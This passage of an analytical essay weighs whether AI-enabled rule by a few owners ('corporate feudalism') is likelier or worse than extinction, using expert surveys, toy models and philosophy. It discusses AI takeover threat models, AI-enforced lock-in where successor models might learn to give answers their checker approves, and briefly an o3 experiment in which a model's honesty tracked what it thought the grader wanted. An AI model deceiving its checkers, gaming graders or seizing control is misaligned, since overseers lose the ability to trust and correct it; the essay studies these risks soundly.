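Frase offers these futures as simplified models. In a review of the 2016 book that grew out of the essay, Szetela notes that Frase isn't interested in which is most likely. Commonweal's reviewer found the book most convincing on scarcity. Even if owners killed no one deliberately, their neglect could kill huge numbers of people. In the summer of 1847, during the Irish famine, government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day. The government closed them that autumn, although Britain was the richest country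 in the world. About a million people, roughly one in eight of the population, died over the whole famine.

Even successful exterminism would not be extinction, because the owners would survive. A reader's comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* gives the example of a billionaire who takes over the Earth and kills almost everyone except a group of loyal followers. That would be one of the worst crimes imaginable, but humanity would still exist. The survivors might still die out later, however. A few thousand people in a handful of enclaves would depend completely on the AI that fed them, and one serious fault or epidemic could kill them all. If the owners had used an engineered disease to kill everyone else, it might also kill them.

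Scarcity may be the least plausible part of the scenario. Suppose that food, shelter and basic medicine cost $2,000 a year per person. Providing them for eight billion people would cost $16 trillion, around 13% of what the world now produces. If automation made the economy ten times larger and prices stayed the same, that share would fall to about 1.3%. If 1,000 owners shared all income equally, 30 of them could pay for everyone with less than half of their income. So everyone could be provided for even if most owners were indifferent, as long as they didn't stop the others from helping. Land could still become expensive, as in the solar example, but the owners would be rich enough to set some aside for farms.

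Some owners might also want people around for less generous reasons. The New Statesman's review quotes Frase's view that "having power over others is, for many powerful people, its own reward". Such owners might keep servants for status even if robots did the job better, but they wouldn't necessarily keep most of the world's population.

Laws and elections protect people better while they last. Property rights could give anyone who owned shares or land an income without work, but many people own neither, and those who do still depend on courts to enforce their rights. Voters can make governments feed people who own nothing. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press had ever suffered a major famine. Under corporate feudalism, people would have to rely much more on the owners' sympathy and on the low cost of supporting them.

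### Would people resist?

People who saw these protections disappearing might fight to keep them. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues, and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who describes a similar scenario, for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. In both scenarios, people mostly watch as society moves towards disaster.

Jedlička finds this hard to reconcile with the history of technology. The scenarios don't adequately explain why people who lost their jobs or freedom wouldn't organise, or why countries with very different institutions would all reach the same outcome. The European Union, for example, has strong workers' rights and social security, while China's government tightly controls its companies. Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they assume that governments with AI-enhanced security forces would contain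 it.

Jedlička expects conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the AI industry, and "anti-AI radicals". The people losing work this time include highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Society could also change abruptly just because people expect superintelligence, before it exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". If fear of losing control led people to stop AI development, the predicted loss of control would not happen.

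The Luddites failed, but English farm workers who smashed threshing machines in the 1830s had more success. The government hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines did not return on the old scale.

Jedlička's argument is a strong objection to the idea that people would lose power smoothly and automatically, but it is less reassuring about how the conflict would end. Jedlička concedes that some paths may still lead to disempowerment, and that a government that suppressed a revolt could delay change for decades or permanently. With AI soldiers, such a government might never face another serious revolt.

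Differences between countries are a better reason to doubt extinction than to doubt feudalism. If a few owners ruled most of the world, most people would live under feudalism even if one country stayed free. But that country could keep humanity alive, as long as the others left it alone.

### War and haste

They might not leave it alone, and might also attack one another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to build superintelligence could lose to a rival, start a war or lose control of its AI. They think China doesn't yet seem determined to race, so they want the United States to avoid provoking it.

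War could start because AI capabilities are hard to assess. Satellites can count missile silos but can't measure what an AI system can do, so two governments might both expect to win. A government might also attack first if it feared that its rival's AI would soon be able to find its nuclear submarines, leaving it unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could protect these weapons even from superintelligence. But a mistaken fear could still make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

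Replacing soldiers with AI would add to this danger. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will conclude that AI should replace human operators because it is faster and may be cheaper. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. An automated system might have passed the warning on as genuine. So human judgment, which makes it harder for a ruler to carry out a coup, can also help prevent a nuclear war. The paper suggests that each country insist that its adversaries keep people in control of their weapons.

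RAND's researchers thought some people would probably survive even a full nuclear war, so such a war would be more likely to destroy a feudal order than to end humanity. Careless deployment of AI is a more direct route to extinction.

Suppose two companies are racing to build superintelligence, and each has an even chance of winning if both test their systems carefully. The chance of a disaster that kills everyone is then 2%. If one company skips the tests, its chance of winning rises to 90% and the chance of disaster rises to 10%. If both skip them, they again have even chances of winning, but the chance of disaster is 18%. A company's chance of winning and surviving would be:

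| | Rival tests carefully | Rival skips tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Company tests carefully** | 49% | 9% |
| **Company skips tests** | 81% | 41% |

Each company improves its own chances by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. Yet if both skip them, each is worse off than if both had been careful, and everyone else faces nine times the risk. The numbers are invented, and real companies might care more about survival than about winning. But the example shows how competition to become the owner could cause extinction even if nobody wanted it.

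A single owner with no serious rivals could test its AI for longer. Corporate feudalism might therefore be less likely to end in extinction under one worldwide cartel than under competing blocs, though it would be harder to escape. But if the cartel's AI turned out to be misaligned, there might be no independent company or government strong enough to stop it.

### What obedient AI would change

Better alignment would reduce that risk, because an AI that follows its owners' instructions is less likely to take over for itself. But better alignment could also make corporate feudalism more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that people can't reliably use a powerful AI to dominate others unless it does what they want.

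In a made-up example, misaligned AI takes control in 30 of 100 possible futures. Better alignment prevents this in 20 of those 30, but in eight of the 20, the owners use their obedient AI to seize power permanently. The other 12 avoid both outcomes, so the world is safer overall. But feudalism has become more likely relative to extinction, because there are eight more feudal futures and 20 fewer in which AI might kill everyone.

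Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off could be avoided. They argue that many current alignment techniques probably make misuse easier, but that other approaches could in principle reduce one danger without increasing the other. They also stress that good governance is needed, because an AI can be perfectly aligned with a person who has terrible aims.

Such an AI could carry out the killings that Frase fears. Alignment would mainly protect the people giving the orders, so if they were careful, a few of them would survive.

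## What do forecasts and surveys say about which is likelier?

No published survey appears to have asked experts whether corporate feudalism or human extinction is likelier. The closest is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and read one another's anonymous reasoning between rounds. In this study, 272 experts from 37 countries assessed 24 AI risks, including power centralisation and misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones), so these two risks can be compared on a single scale.

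### Two dangers on one scale

The experts first answered in September 2025. In October they saw how the rest of the panel had answered, along with the panel's comments, and could change their own ratings. They did the same in November, and 214 completed all three rounds.

For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments take no new precautions against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they take affordable ones. These were the average chances of catastrophic harm by 2030 for four of the risks:

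| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |

Saeri and colleagues report that precautions cut the figure for misalignment by 8 points to 9%, which implies 17% without them. The 95% interval for power centralisation runs from 12.1% to 24.8%, so a one-point gap between the two risks doesn't show which is likelier. The interval reflects only how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, and doesn't account for errors the whole field might share.

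Precautions reduced the figure for misalignment by nearly half and the figure for power centralisation by about two fifths. One expert called power centralisation "stubbornly persistent" because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it, which technical fixes can't easily change. That is plausible, but a two-point gap is weak evidence for it. The researchers deliberately kept their description of the precautions short, so experts may have imagined very different policies, such as better safety testing, which they would expect to help with misalignment, or tougher competition law, which they would expect to help with power centralisation.

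### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined "catastrophic" broadly. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, published the full scale, with separate thresholds for ten kinds of harm. Catastrophic outcomes include more than a million deaths, a financial loss of $100 billion, a total surveillance state and "authoritarian lock-in". If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied.

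A loss of $100 billion is far from either corporate feudalism or human extinction. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach that threshold even in an otherwise flourishing future. When another panellist rated power centralisation, they were thinking of large AI companies squeezing start-ups out of the market. But the breakdown of democratic institutions followed by an authoritarian takeover counted only as "severe", one level down, unless the collapse was global. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not match, and that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

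Assuming precautions were in place, the panel gave environmental harm a 12% chance of causing catastrophe, higher than misalignment. Hardly anyone thinks that the electricity used by data centres is likelier than misaligned AI to kill everyone, so the experts must have had harms less severe than extinction in mind. Many who rated the other risks probably did too.

Estimates were much lower in an earlier forecasting tournament that used a stricter definition of catastrophe, requiring about 800 million deaths. They put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's figure for misalignment is about 50 times the top of that range. Different people made the two sets of estimates, so the definition may not explain the whole difference.

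The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misaligned systems that design weapons or copy themselves, so an expert who feared extinction could have expressed that fear under at least two headings. An expert who feared feudalism could have expressed it under power centralisation, unemployment or mass surveillance. Adding the headings together would count some futures twice, and using only one would leave some out.

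Corporate feudalism also has to last, and five years is too short a time to judge whether it would. If a few owners took control in 2029, nobody could know by 2030 whether their rule was permanent. The study is therefore better evidence that experts take both dangers seriously than that one is more likely than the other.

### Who answered

Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Eighty claimed expertise in power centralisation and 125 in misalignment. The comparison is therefore partly between two groups of people who had chosen to study the danger they were rating.

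Everyone did pick the three risks, out of all 24, that concerned them most. Power centralisation came second, picked by 23.5%, or about 64 people. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* gives 18% for misalignment, or about 49 people. That figure may be unreliable, because the article says fraud was the panel's top concern, whereas the study lists weapons and cyberattacks. If it is right, somewhat more of the panel worried about power centralisation than about AI with its own goals. That doesn't show the panel thought power centralisation was likelier, since a person might worry more about a danger because governments are ignoring it.

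Some experts joined through a public form. The researchers invited 826 directly or through colleagues, and 163 of those completed the survey. People who worry about AI were probably more willing to take part. Only nine of those who gave an employer worked for a leading AI company, and about four fifths of the panel came from Europe or North America. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, didn't present the numbers as predictions, telling Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, "We're not saying these things are definitely going to happen."

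### Forecasts of extinction

Researchers have been asking about extinction for longer, though they have often combined it with other outcomes. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a 2012–14 survey on the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", such as human extinction. People in speculative fields, such as the philosophy of AI, put it at around 20%, while ordinary technical researchers put it at around 7%. Both groups had some claim to expertise, so the answer depended heavily on who counted as an expert.

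The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 covered human extinction but not corporate feudalism. Its participants were 80 specialists in various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events a few months or years ahead. The typical AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the typical superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants debated for months, but their estimates barely converged. Even excluding the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the estimates ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

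In spring 2023, a follow-up exercise brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were worried about it. By the end, the sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. They disagreed much less about the chance of a wider set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or wellbeing. The sceptics put that at 30% and the worried group at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things might go wrong, which a forecast that stops at 2100 can't show.

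The largest survey took place later that year, with responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. When the question specified people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause, the median was 10%. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI might cause the outcome. Different researchers answered each version, and the more specific question probably made the danger easier to picture.

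The same researchers rated how much concern various dangers deserved. Around 73% thought that rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about AI worsening economic inequality. Fewer were that concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals causing a catastrophe. These ratings fit the Delphi panel's priorities, but they don't show that feudalism is more likely than extinction, because a dictator who uses AI for surveillance may still lose power, and inequality can grow for decades without putting anyone in permanent control.

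More recent estimates come from people who are unusually worried. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit for leaders in existential risk gave a median probability of 25% to human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% but thought disempowerment was much likelier, so the 25% may overstate how likely the group thinks extinction is.

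Nearly three quarters of these respondents wanted their field to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, they leaned slightly towards putting less into preventing takeover by misaligned AI. A critic objected that the organisers had invited people who broadly agreed with one another and had given them essays promoting work on power concentration. One of the organisers replied that many had probably answered before reading the essays. The question was about where extra effort would do the most good, so someone who thought misaligned AI was the more likely danger could still favour more work on power concentration because so few people work on it.

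In September 2026, Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10%, which is the most alarming of the recent estimates.

| Date | Who answered | Outcome | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| 2022 | AI specialists | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| 2023 | AI researchers | Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by AI | 5–10% |
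| February 2026 | Summit attendees | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
| September 2026 | Hubinger | Extinction caused by AI within ten years | Above 10% |

If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years would mean about 1.05% a year, and the AI specialists' 3% by 2100 would mean about 0.04% a year. Hubinger's estimate of the annual risk would then be more than 25 times as high. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is constant, so this is a rough comparison.

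Both estimates from 2026 are higher than the earlier ones, but this doesn't show that experts have become more worried, because each row describes different people and most describe different outcomes. Hubinger's estimate is one person's judgement. He knows a great deal about how Anthropic trains and tests its models, but he also chose a career in preventing AI disasters, and people who think such disasters are very unlikely seldom do that.

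None of these forecasters has a track record on extinction. Nobody would survive to confirm a correct prediction of it, and survival so far doesn't rule it out later. Success at easier questions may not help much either. Participants in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Because both groups underestimated AI on this question, there is some reason to distrust their very low estimates of extinction. It is a weak reason, since an AI can be excellent at mathematics without having goals that would lead it to harm people.

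### Where the balance lies

Forecasters have given feudalism far less attention than extinction. The most detailed estimate so far, from the Forethought newsletter, is a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, if superintelligence arrives and researchers solve alignment.

A simple model can put that figure on the same footing as an estimate of extinction. Let *a* be the chance that researchers solve alignment, given that superintelligence arrives. Suppose that if they fail, AI takes over half of the time, and that half of all takeovers lead to extinction. Then:

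chance of feudalism = *a* × 0.23

chance of extinction = (1 − *a*) × 0.5 × 0.5

The two are equal when:

*a* = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.23) ≈ 52%

Feudalism is likelier if *a* is higher than that, and extinction is likelier if *a* is lower. For example, someone who gave researchers an 80% chance of solving alignment would put feudalism at 18.4% and extinction at 5%. Someone who gave them a 20% chance would put feudalism at 4.6% and extinction at 20%.

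The two figures of one half are assumptions, and the balance point depends heavily on the second, the share of takeovers that lead to extinction. An AI that had taken control might have little reason to kill everyone, for reasons covered in the discussion of RAND's scenarios. If only 20% of takeovers led to extinction, the balance point would fall to about 30%. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has guessed that literal extinction would follow about 25% of takeovers, which would put the balance point at about 35%.

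None of the surveys measured *a*, but some of the answers imply a value for it. If every summit attendee had been thinking only of AI takeover and been certain that superintelligence would arrive, their median of 25% would imply that *a* is 50%. That is just below the first balance point and well above the others. On those assumptions, even a group of people who work on existential risk should think extinction slightly more likely if half of takeovers lead to extinction, and feudalism clearly more likely if a fifth do.

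If we use the AI researchers' median of 5%, *a* is 90%, feudalism has a 20.7% chance and extinction has a 2.5% chance. Many of the researchers may have answered 5% because they doubted that superintelligence would arrive. If they gave it only a 50% chance, *a* would be 80%, and feudalism would fall to 9.2% while extinction stayed at 2.5%. So anyone who is relaxed about misaligned AI but accepts the 23% should be much more worried about feudalism than about extinction. But someone who thinks alarm about AI is overdone might also think the 23%, which is one author's estimate of a seizure of power, is too high.

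The model also leaves out some routes. Feudalism might not need superintelligence, since ordinary automation could weaken most people's bargaining power. If superintelligence has a 70% chance of arriving and feudalism has a 10% chance of developing without it, the balance point falls from 52% to 43%, with half of takeovers still leading to extinction. But a feudal order might also end in extinction. If a quarter of the feudal orders in the original model did, and only those that lasted counted as feudalism, the balance point would rise to 68%.

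Extinction through misuse would change the balance point less. If people used obedient AI to cause extinction, perhaps with an engineered disease, in 2% of the futures where researchers solved alignment, the balance point would rise only from 52% to 54%.

### How the definition changes the answer

The 23% depends on an arbitrary limit of 25 people. A world run by 300 shareholders, executives and officials could be just as hard for everyone else to escape. A narrower definition of corporate feudalism, counting only rule by company leaders without a head of government as a partner, would cover at most 8 of the 23 percentage points.

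The table below shows how high *a* must be for feudalism to be as likely as extinction. The 50% in the last row is an invented figure for the broader definition.

| What counts as feudalism | Its chance if researchers solve alignment | Balance point if 50% of takeovers cause extinction | If 25% do | If 20% do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders rule without a head of government | 8% | 76% | 61% | 56% |
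| Fewer than 25 people control the future | 23% | 52% | 35% | 30% |
| Several hundred owners and officials control it | 50% | 33% | 20% | 17% |

Someone who thought researchers had an even chance of solving alignment would find extinction likelier in every cell of the first row and feudalism likelier in every cell of the last. In the middle row, the answer would depend on what happened after a takeover. Two people could therefore agree about every fact and still disagree about which danger was likelier, because one was thinking of rule by a few company founders and the other of rule by a whole class.

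Human rule and AI takeover may also be difficult to distinguish. *New 80k problem profile*, a forum post introducing 80,000 Hours' work on power concentration, reports the objection that most takeovers would involve both people and AI systems seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which was in charge. A president might seize power with help from an AI that was quietly pursuing its own goals, or an AI might keep a president in office because people obeyed him.

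In a made-up set of 100 takeovers, people are clearly in charge of 30, AI is clearly in charge of another 30, and the remaining 40 are mixed. Half of the AI takeovers lead to extinction, and none of the human ones do. Counting the mixed cases as human takeovers gives 70 feudal futures and 15 extinctions, while counting them as AI takeovers gives 30 feudal futures and 35 extinctions.

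## If feudalism is likelier, is it also the greater danger?

Extinction could be the greater danger even if corporate feudalism is more likely. Drivers scrape their cars far more often than they die in them, but dying is the bigger worry. How much a danger matters depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how long it would last. Extinction is permanent, while a feudal order might fall after two centuries.

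### Catastrophes with survivors

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put permanent oppression in the same category as annihilation. He sorted dangers by scope, from one person to all of humanity, and by whether the victims could recover. People can recover from an "endurable" disaster, or at least cope with the results. A "terminal" one kills its victims or permanently ruins their chance of the sort of life they want. A life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people. Bostrom reserved the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, and divided them into four classes:

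- **Bangs:** a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life from Earth.
- **Crunches:** people survive but can never develop much further.
- **Shrieks:** a far more advanced civilisation develops, but achieves only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable.
- **Whimpers:** an advanced civilisation slowly and irreversibly loses the things people value.

Bostrom lists a repressive world government as a shriek, so permanent corporate feudalism would probably be one too. If the owners stopped technical progress to protect their position, feudalism would be a crunch instead.

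Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form with little or no value. According to an EA Forum article, he sorts dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Nobody wants an "undesired" dystopia, some want an "enforced" one, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, and most want a "desired" one. Corporate feudalism would normally be enforced, since the owners benefit. It could become desired if the owners taught later generations to approve of it.

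A permanent feudal order is a dystopia in Ord's sense only if it destroys most of the value the future could have had. This test is stricter than the definition of corporate feudalism. People who were healthy, rich and powerless would have lost their say over the future, but perhaps not most of what makes life worth living.

### Weighing probability against severity

Suppose that feudalism is four times as likely as extinction, that half of all feudal orders turn out to be permanent, and that a permanent one loses 30% as much as extinction. If the expected loss from extinction is 1, the expected loss from feudalism is:

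4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Extinction is then the greater danger, although feudalism is much likelier. The calculation leaves out the harm from feudal orders that eventually fall. Different numbers can easily reverse the result:

| Change to the example | Expected loss from feudalism (extinction = 1) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 |
| Feudalism is only as likely as extinction | 0.15 |
| Feudalism is eight times as likely | 1.2 |
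| 90% of feudal orders are permanent | 1.08 |
| A permanent order loses 60% as much as extinction | 1.2 |
| 70% are permanent, and each loses 40% as much | 1.12 |

Temporary feudal orders could also make feudalism the greater danger if each destroyed more than 20% as much value as extinction would. They would fall far short of that if humanity would otherwise have a very long future. An order that lasted 1,000 years and took away 30% of life's value during that time would remove only 0.03% of the value of a million-year future.

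The 30% is the hardest of these numbers to defend, because feudal orders could differ so much. 80,000 Hours points out that AI might make most people better off than today's richest, if the rulers allowed it. Rulers who were certain of keeping power would also have less reason to censor or torture anyone, though they might still do so out of spite or fanaticism. The philosopher William MacAskill is less hopeful, arguing in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that people who seize worldwide power are more likely than others to be sadists, narcissists or psychopaths, and might torture their enemies for fun.

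A few terrible orders could greatly raise the average loss. If nine in ten permanent orders each caused 30% of the loss from extinction and the tenth caused 230%, the average would still reach 50%. But an order could be that much worse than extinction only if some lives are worse than no life.

### Whose losses count?

Moral views differ on how much extinction would take away. Karnofsky, in *Debating myself on whether “extra lives lived” are as good*, asks whether preventing it is like saving the eight billion people alive today, the 80 billion who will live over the next ten generations, or the 625 quadrillion who could ever be born. On the last count, people alive today are about one in 78 million of those at stake. Anyone who gives future people equal weight will therefore care most about whether an outcome is permanent. Extinction takes away the whole future and permanent feudalism part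 of it, so the example's 0.6 does not change.

Other people think that failing to create someone harms nobody, so they count only those who will exist whatever happens. For simplicity, we can take these to be the people alive now. Most of them would rather live under an oppressive order than die, so extinction is still the worse outcome. But for someone with 40 years left, an order that lasts 50 years is about as bad as one that lasts forever, so the 50% chance of permanence drops out of the calculation. The expected loss from feudalism becomes 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which makes feudalism the greater danger. Permanence would matter again if medicine let today's people live for centuries.

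This view faces what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A feudal order would change who met whom and when they had children, so the people living under it centuries later would not have existed without it. On the strictest version of the view, their oppression doesn't count as long as their lives are worth living.

On a third view, a life of severe oppression is worse than no life. The Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp, quoted by the bioethics news site BioEdge (2025), suggests that extinction may seem so bad partly because we fail to recognise how awful extreme agony is. Crisp was writing about suffering that already exists, but the argument would be stronger if a regime tortured people forever. If a free future is worth 1, an empty one 0 and a cruel feudal one −0.5, the feudal future loses 1.5 times as much as extinction, so its expected loss is 4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3.

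| Ethical view | Worse outcome, if each were certain | Expected loss from feudalism (extinction = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Future generations count equally | Extinction | 0.6 |
| Only people alive today count | Extinction | 1.2 |
| Life under the order is worse than none | Permanent feudalism | 3.0 |

The last row's assumption that every permanent order is cruel is far too pessimistic. Few people would say medieval serfs would have been better off never having lived, and a company that gave everyone food and medicine in return for obedience might treat people better than most lords did.

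### What would be left after extinction?

Extinction might not destroy all of the future's value, because another civilisation could replace ours. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation in the hundreds of millions of years Earth has left. If none did, he gives about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these estimates imply roughly a 25% chance that nobody replaces us. If the replacements were as good as we are, the expected loss from extinction would be only a quarter as large, and the 0.6 in the example would become 2.4.

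That reasoning fits extinction by pandemic better than extinction by AI. An AI that killed everyone would probably stay in control and build its own civilisation, so the size of the loss would depend on how valuable that civilisation was.

Tom Davidson considers a related question in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, and leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad. He thinks today's AI models are kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, because developers reward those traits in training, whereas evolution often rewarded selfishness. But the comparison that matters is between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power. An AI takeover would mean that alignment had at least partly failed, while a human takeover would probably put an unusually ruthless person in charge. People are also likelier than AI to want revenge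 or enjoy cruelty.

Davidson also gives the best reason to doubt this. Future models may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward productivity, and such a model might fill the universe with something of almost no value to anyone. The o3 experiment, in which a model's honesty came to depend on what it thought the grader wanted, suggests this worry is real. A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalled that several people there had considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better. Davidson was also comparing takeovers in general, and an AI that had killed eight billion people would have shown worse values than one that merely took control.

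### Could a feudal order be permanent?

In extracts from his essay "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan notes that the main totalitarian governments, which try to control every part of people's lives, didn't last long. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. Caplan wonders whether this was in the nature of such regimes or just good luck.

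Caplan thought the weak point of totalitarian regimes was succession, and that the existence of free countries made it weaker. A regime that shut out foreign influence would fall behind its rivals, while one that let it in might raise a generation of leaders who no longer believed in the cause. A world government would avoid this dilemma because it would have no rivals. Caplan therefore feared that people might create one to deal with some other catastrophe and end up with something worse. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand, according to Econlib (2008). 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough calculation of below 1% for stable totalitarianism.

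AI could deal with the problem of succession in a way that wasn't open to Stalin. MacAskill summarises a method from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. A ruling group with no serious rivals could:

1. write down the rules it wants to preserve, and train an AI to understand and enforce them;
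2. give that AI control of the police and the army, or build every military and police robot to obey the rules;
3. store copies of the AI in many places, so that no single accident or attack could destroy it;
4. restart the original copy from time to time, to check whether later versions still follow the rules.

MacAskill compares the last step to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court.

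The rulers might not need to conquer everyone. If new weapons made defence much easier than attack, each bloc could keep its own territory indefinitely, and two blocs could build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them. The rulers might not need much repression either, because if they could choose the preferences of the AI systems and children that made up the next generation, the population might sincerely support them.

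Permanence is still a very demanding standard, because an order's yearly risk of falling would have to keep shrinking. An order with a constant 1% chance of falling each year would last a century on average, but its chance of surviving for a thousand years would be about 1 in 23,000.

MacAskill thinks this could happen and calls it "lock-in escape velocity". Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure their rule for another 20, then another 40, and so on. If each period carried a 10% risk of collapse, the order would have a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, but would almost certainly fall in the end. If the risk started at 10% and halved with each period, the order would have about an 81% chance of never falling.

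### What could bring it down?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that long life produces stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely and still change their values a lot. Software can also last forever, but it needs constant changes and tends to decay. Hanson also thinks a single power could take over the world only if AI improved extraordinarily fast, which he considers unlikely.

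Firms and nations have never had anything like the fourth step in the list, since no company can bring back its founder to judge what it has become. But the original AI would have to check successors that might be far more capable, and they could learn to give whatever answers it would approve. A small flaw would also have unlimited time to appear. An order that relied on AI to stay in power forever would therefore need much better alignment than one that had to last only for its founders' lifetimes.

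The rulers might also quarrel. In 43 BC Octavian, Mark Antony and Lepidus agreed to share control of the Roman world. Octavian forced Lepidus out seven years later and defeated Antony at Actium in 31 BC. This freed no one else, because Octavian became the first emperor and emperors ruled for centuries. A quarrel among AI owners would help ordinary people only if one side needed their support or if the fighting destroyed the systems used to control them. The owners' need for one another's chips might only delay such a quarrel.

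Successors have seldom ended a dictatorship, though they have sometimes made it milder. An AI that kept following a dead ruler's instructions would prevent even that improvement.

New technology has displaced many elites. MacAskill expects this to stop once people have discovered nearly everything there is to discover. But a feudal order based on AI would begin during what might be the fastest period of invention in history, and would have to survive that period first.

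Caplan's regimes may also be the wrong comparison, since corporate feudalism needn't resemble Stalinism. Milder systems have lasted much longer. A law code of 1649 tied Russian serfs to their lords' land, and they remained serfs until 1861. The tsar freed them partly because defeat in the Crimean War had shown how far Russia had fallen behind Britain and France, which supports Caplan's view that outside rivals matter. North Korea is a partial exception, because the Kim family has passed on power twice next door to a much richer and freer country. The regime has relied heavily on China, though.

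All of these regimes had rivals and human soldiers, so their record is much weaker evidence about an order with neither. The 50% chance of permanence in the example therefore depends mostly on how many feudal orders would survive long enough to be free of both.

### Fewer rulers, fewer values

A permanent order would also preserve its rulers' moral mistakes. 80,000 Hours asks us to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. Roman writers argued about how to treat slaves, but hardly any thought slavery should end. MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to justify their views to those who disagree, but a dictator could avoid such people.

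MacAskill adds that a dictatorship loses the benefits of compromise. If one group wants to keep the Earth wild and another wants to build cities in space, both can have most of what they want. A ruler who cares about neither goal has no reason to offer them anything. This is one reason he thinks work on the quality of the future matters so much. According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, he argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives could be worth about as much as making sure it survives.

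More rulers would bring dangers too. They would find it harder to agree, and might threaten or fight one another. If each of them controlled weapons that could destroy civilisation, a single fanatic might be enough to do it. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would devote great power to helping everyone else, and one in a million would use it to destroy everything. If chance decided who ruled, these would be the odds of finding at least one of each:

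| Number of rulers | At least one exceptional altruist | At least one destroyer |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.25% | 0.0025% |
| 300 | 3% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | Almost 100% | 63% |

One altruist could do a lot of good if the other rulers were merely indifferent, much as a few generous owners could pay for everyone's basic needs. On these invented figures, going from 25 rulers to 10,000 adds a large benefit and little risk, while going to a million adds mostly risk. The last column is probably too pessimistic, because the other rulers would try hard to stop a destroyer.

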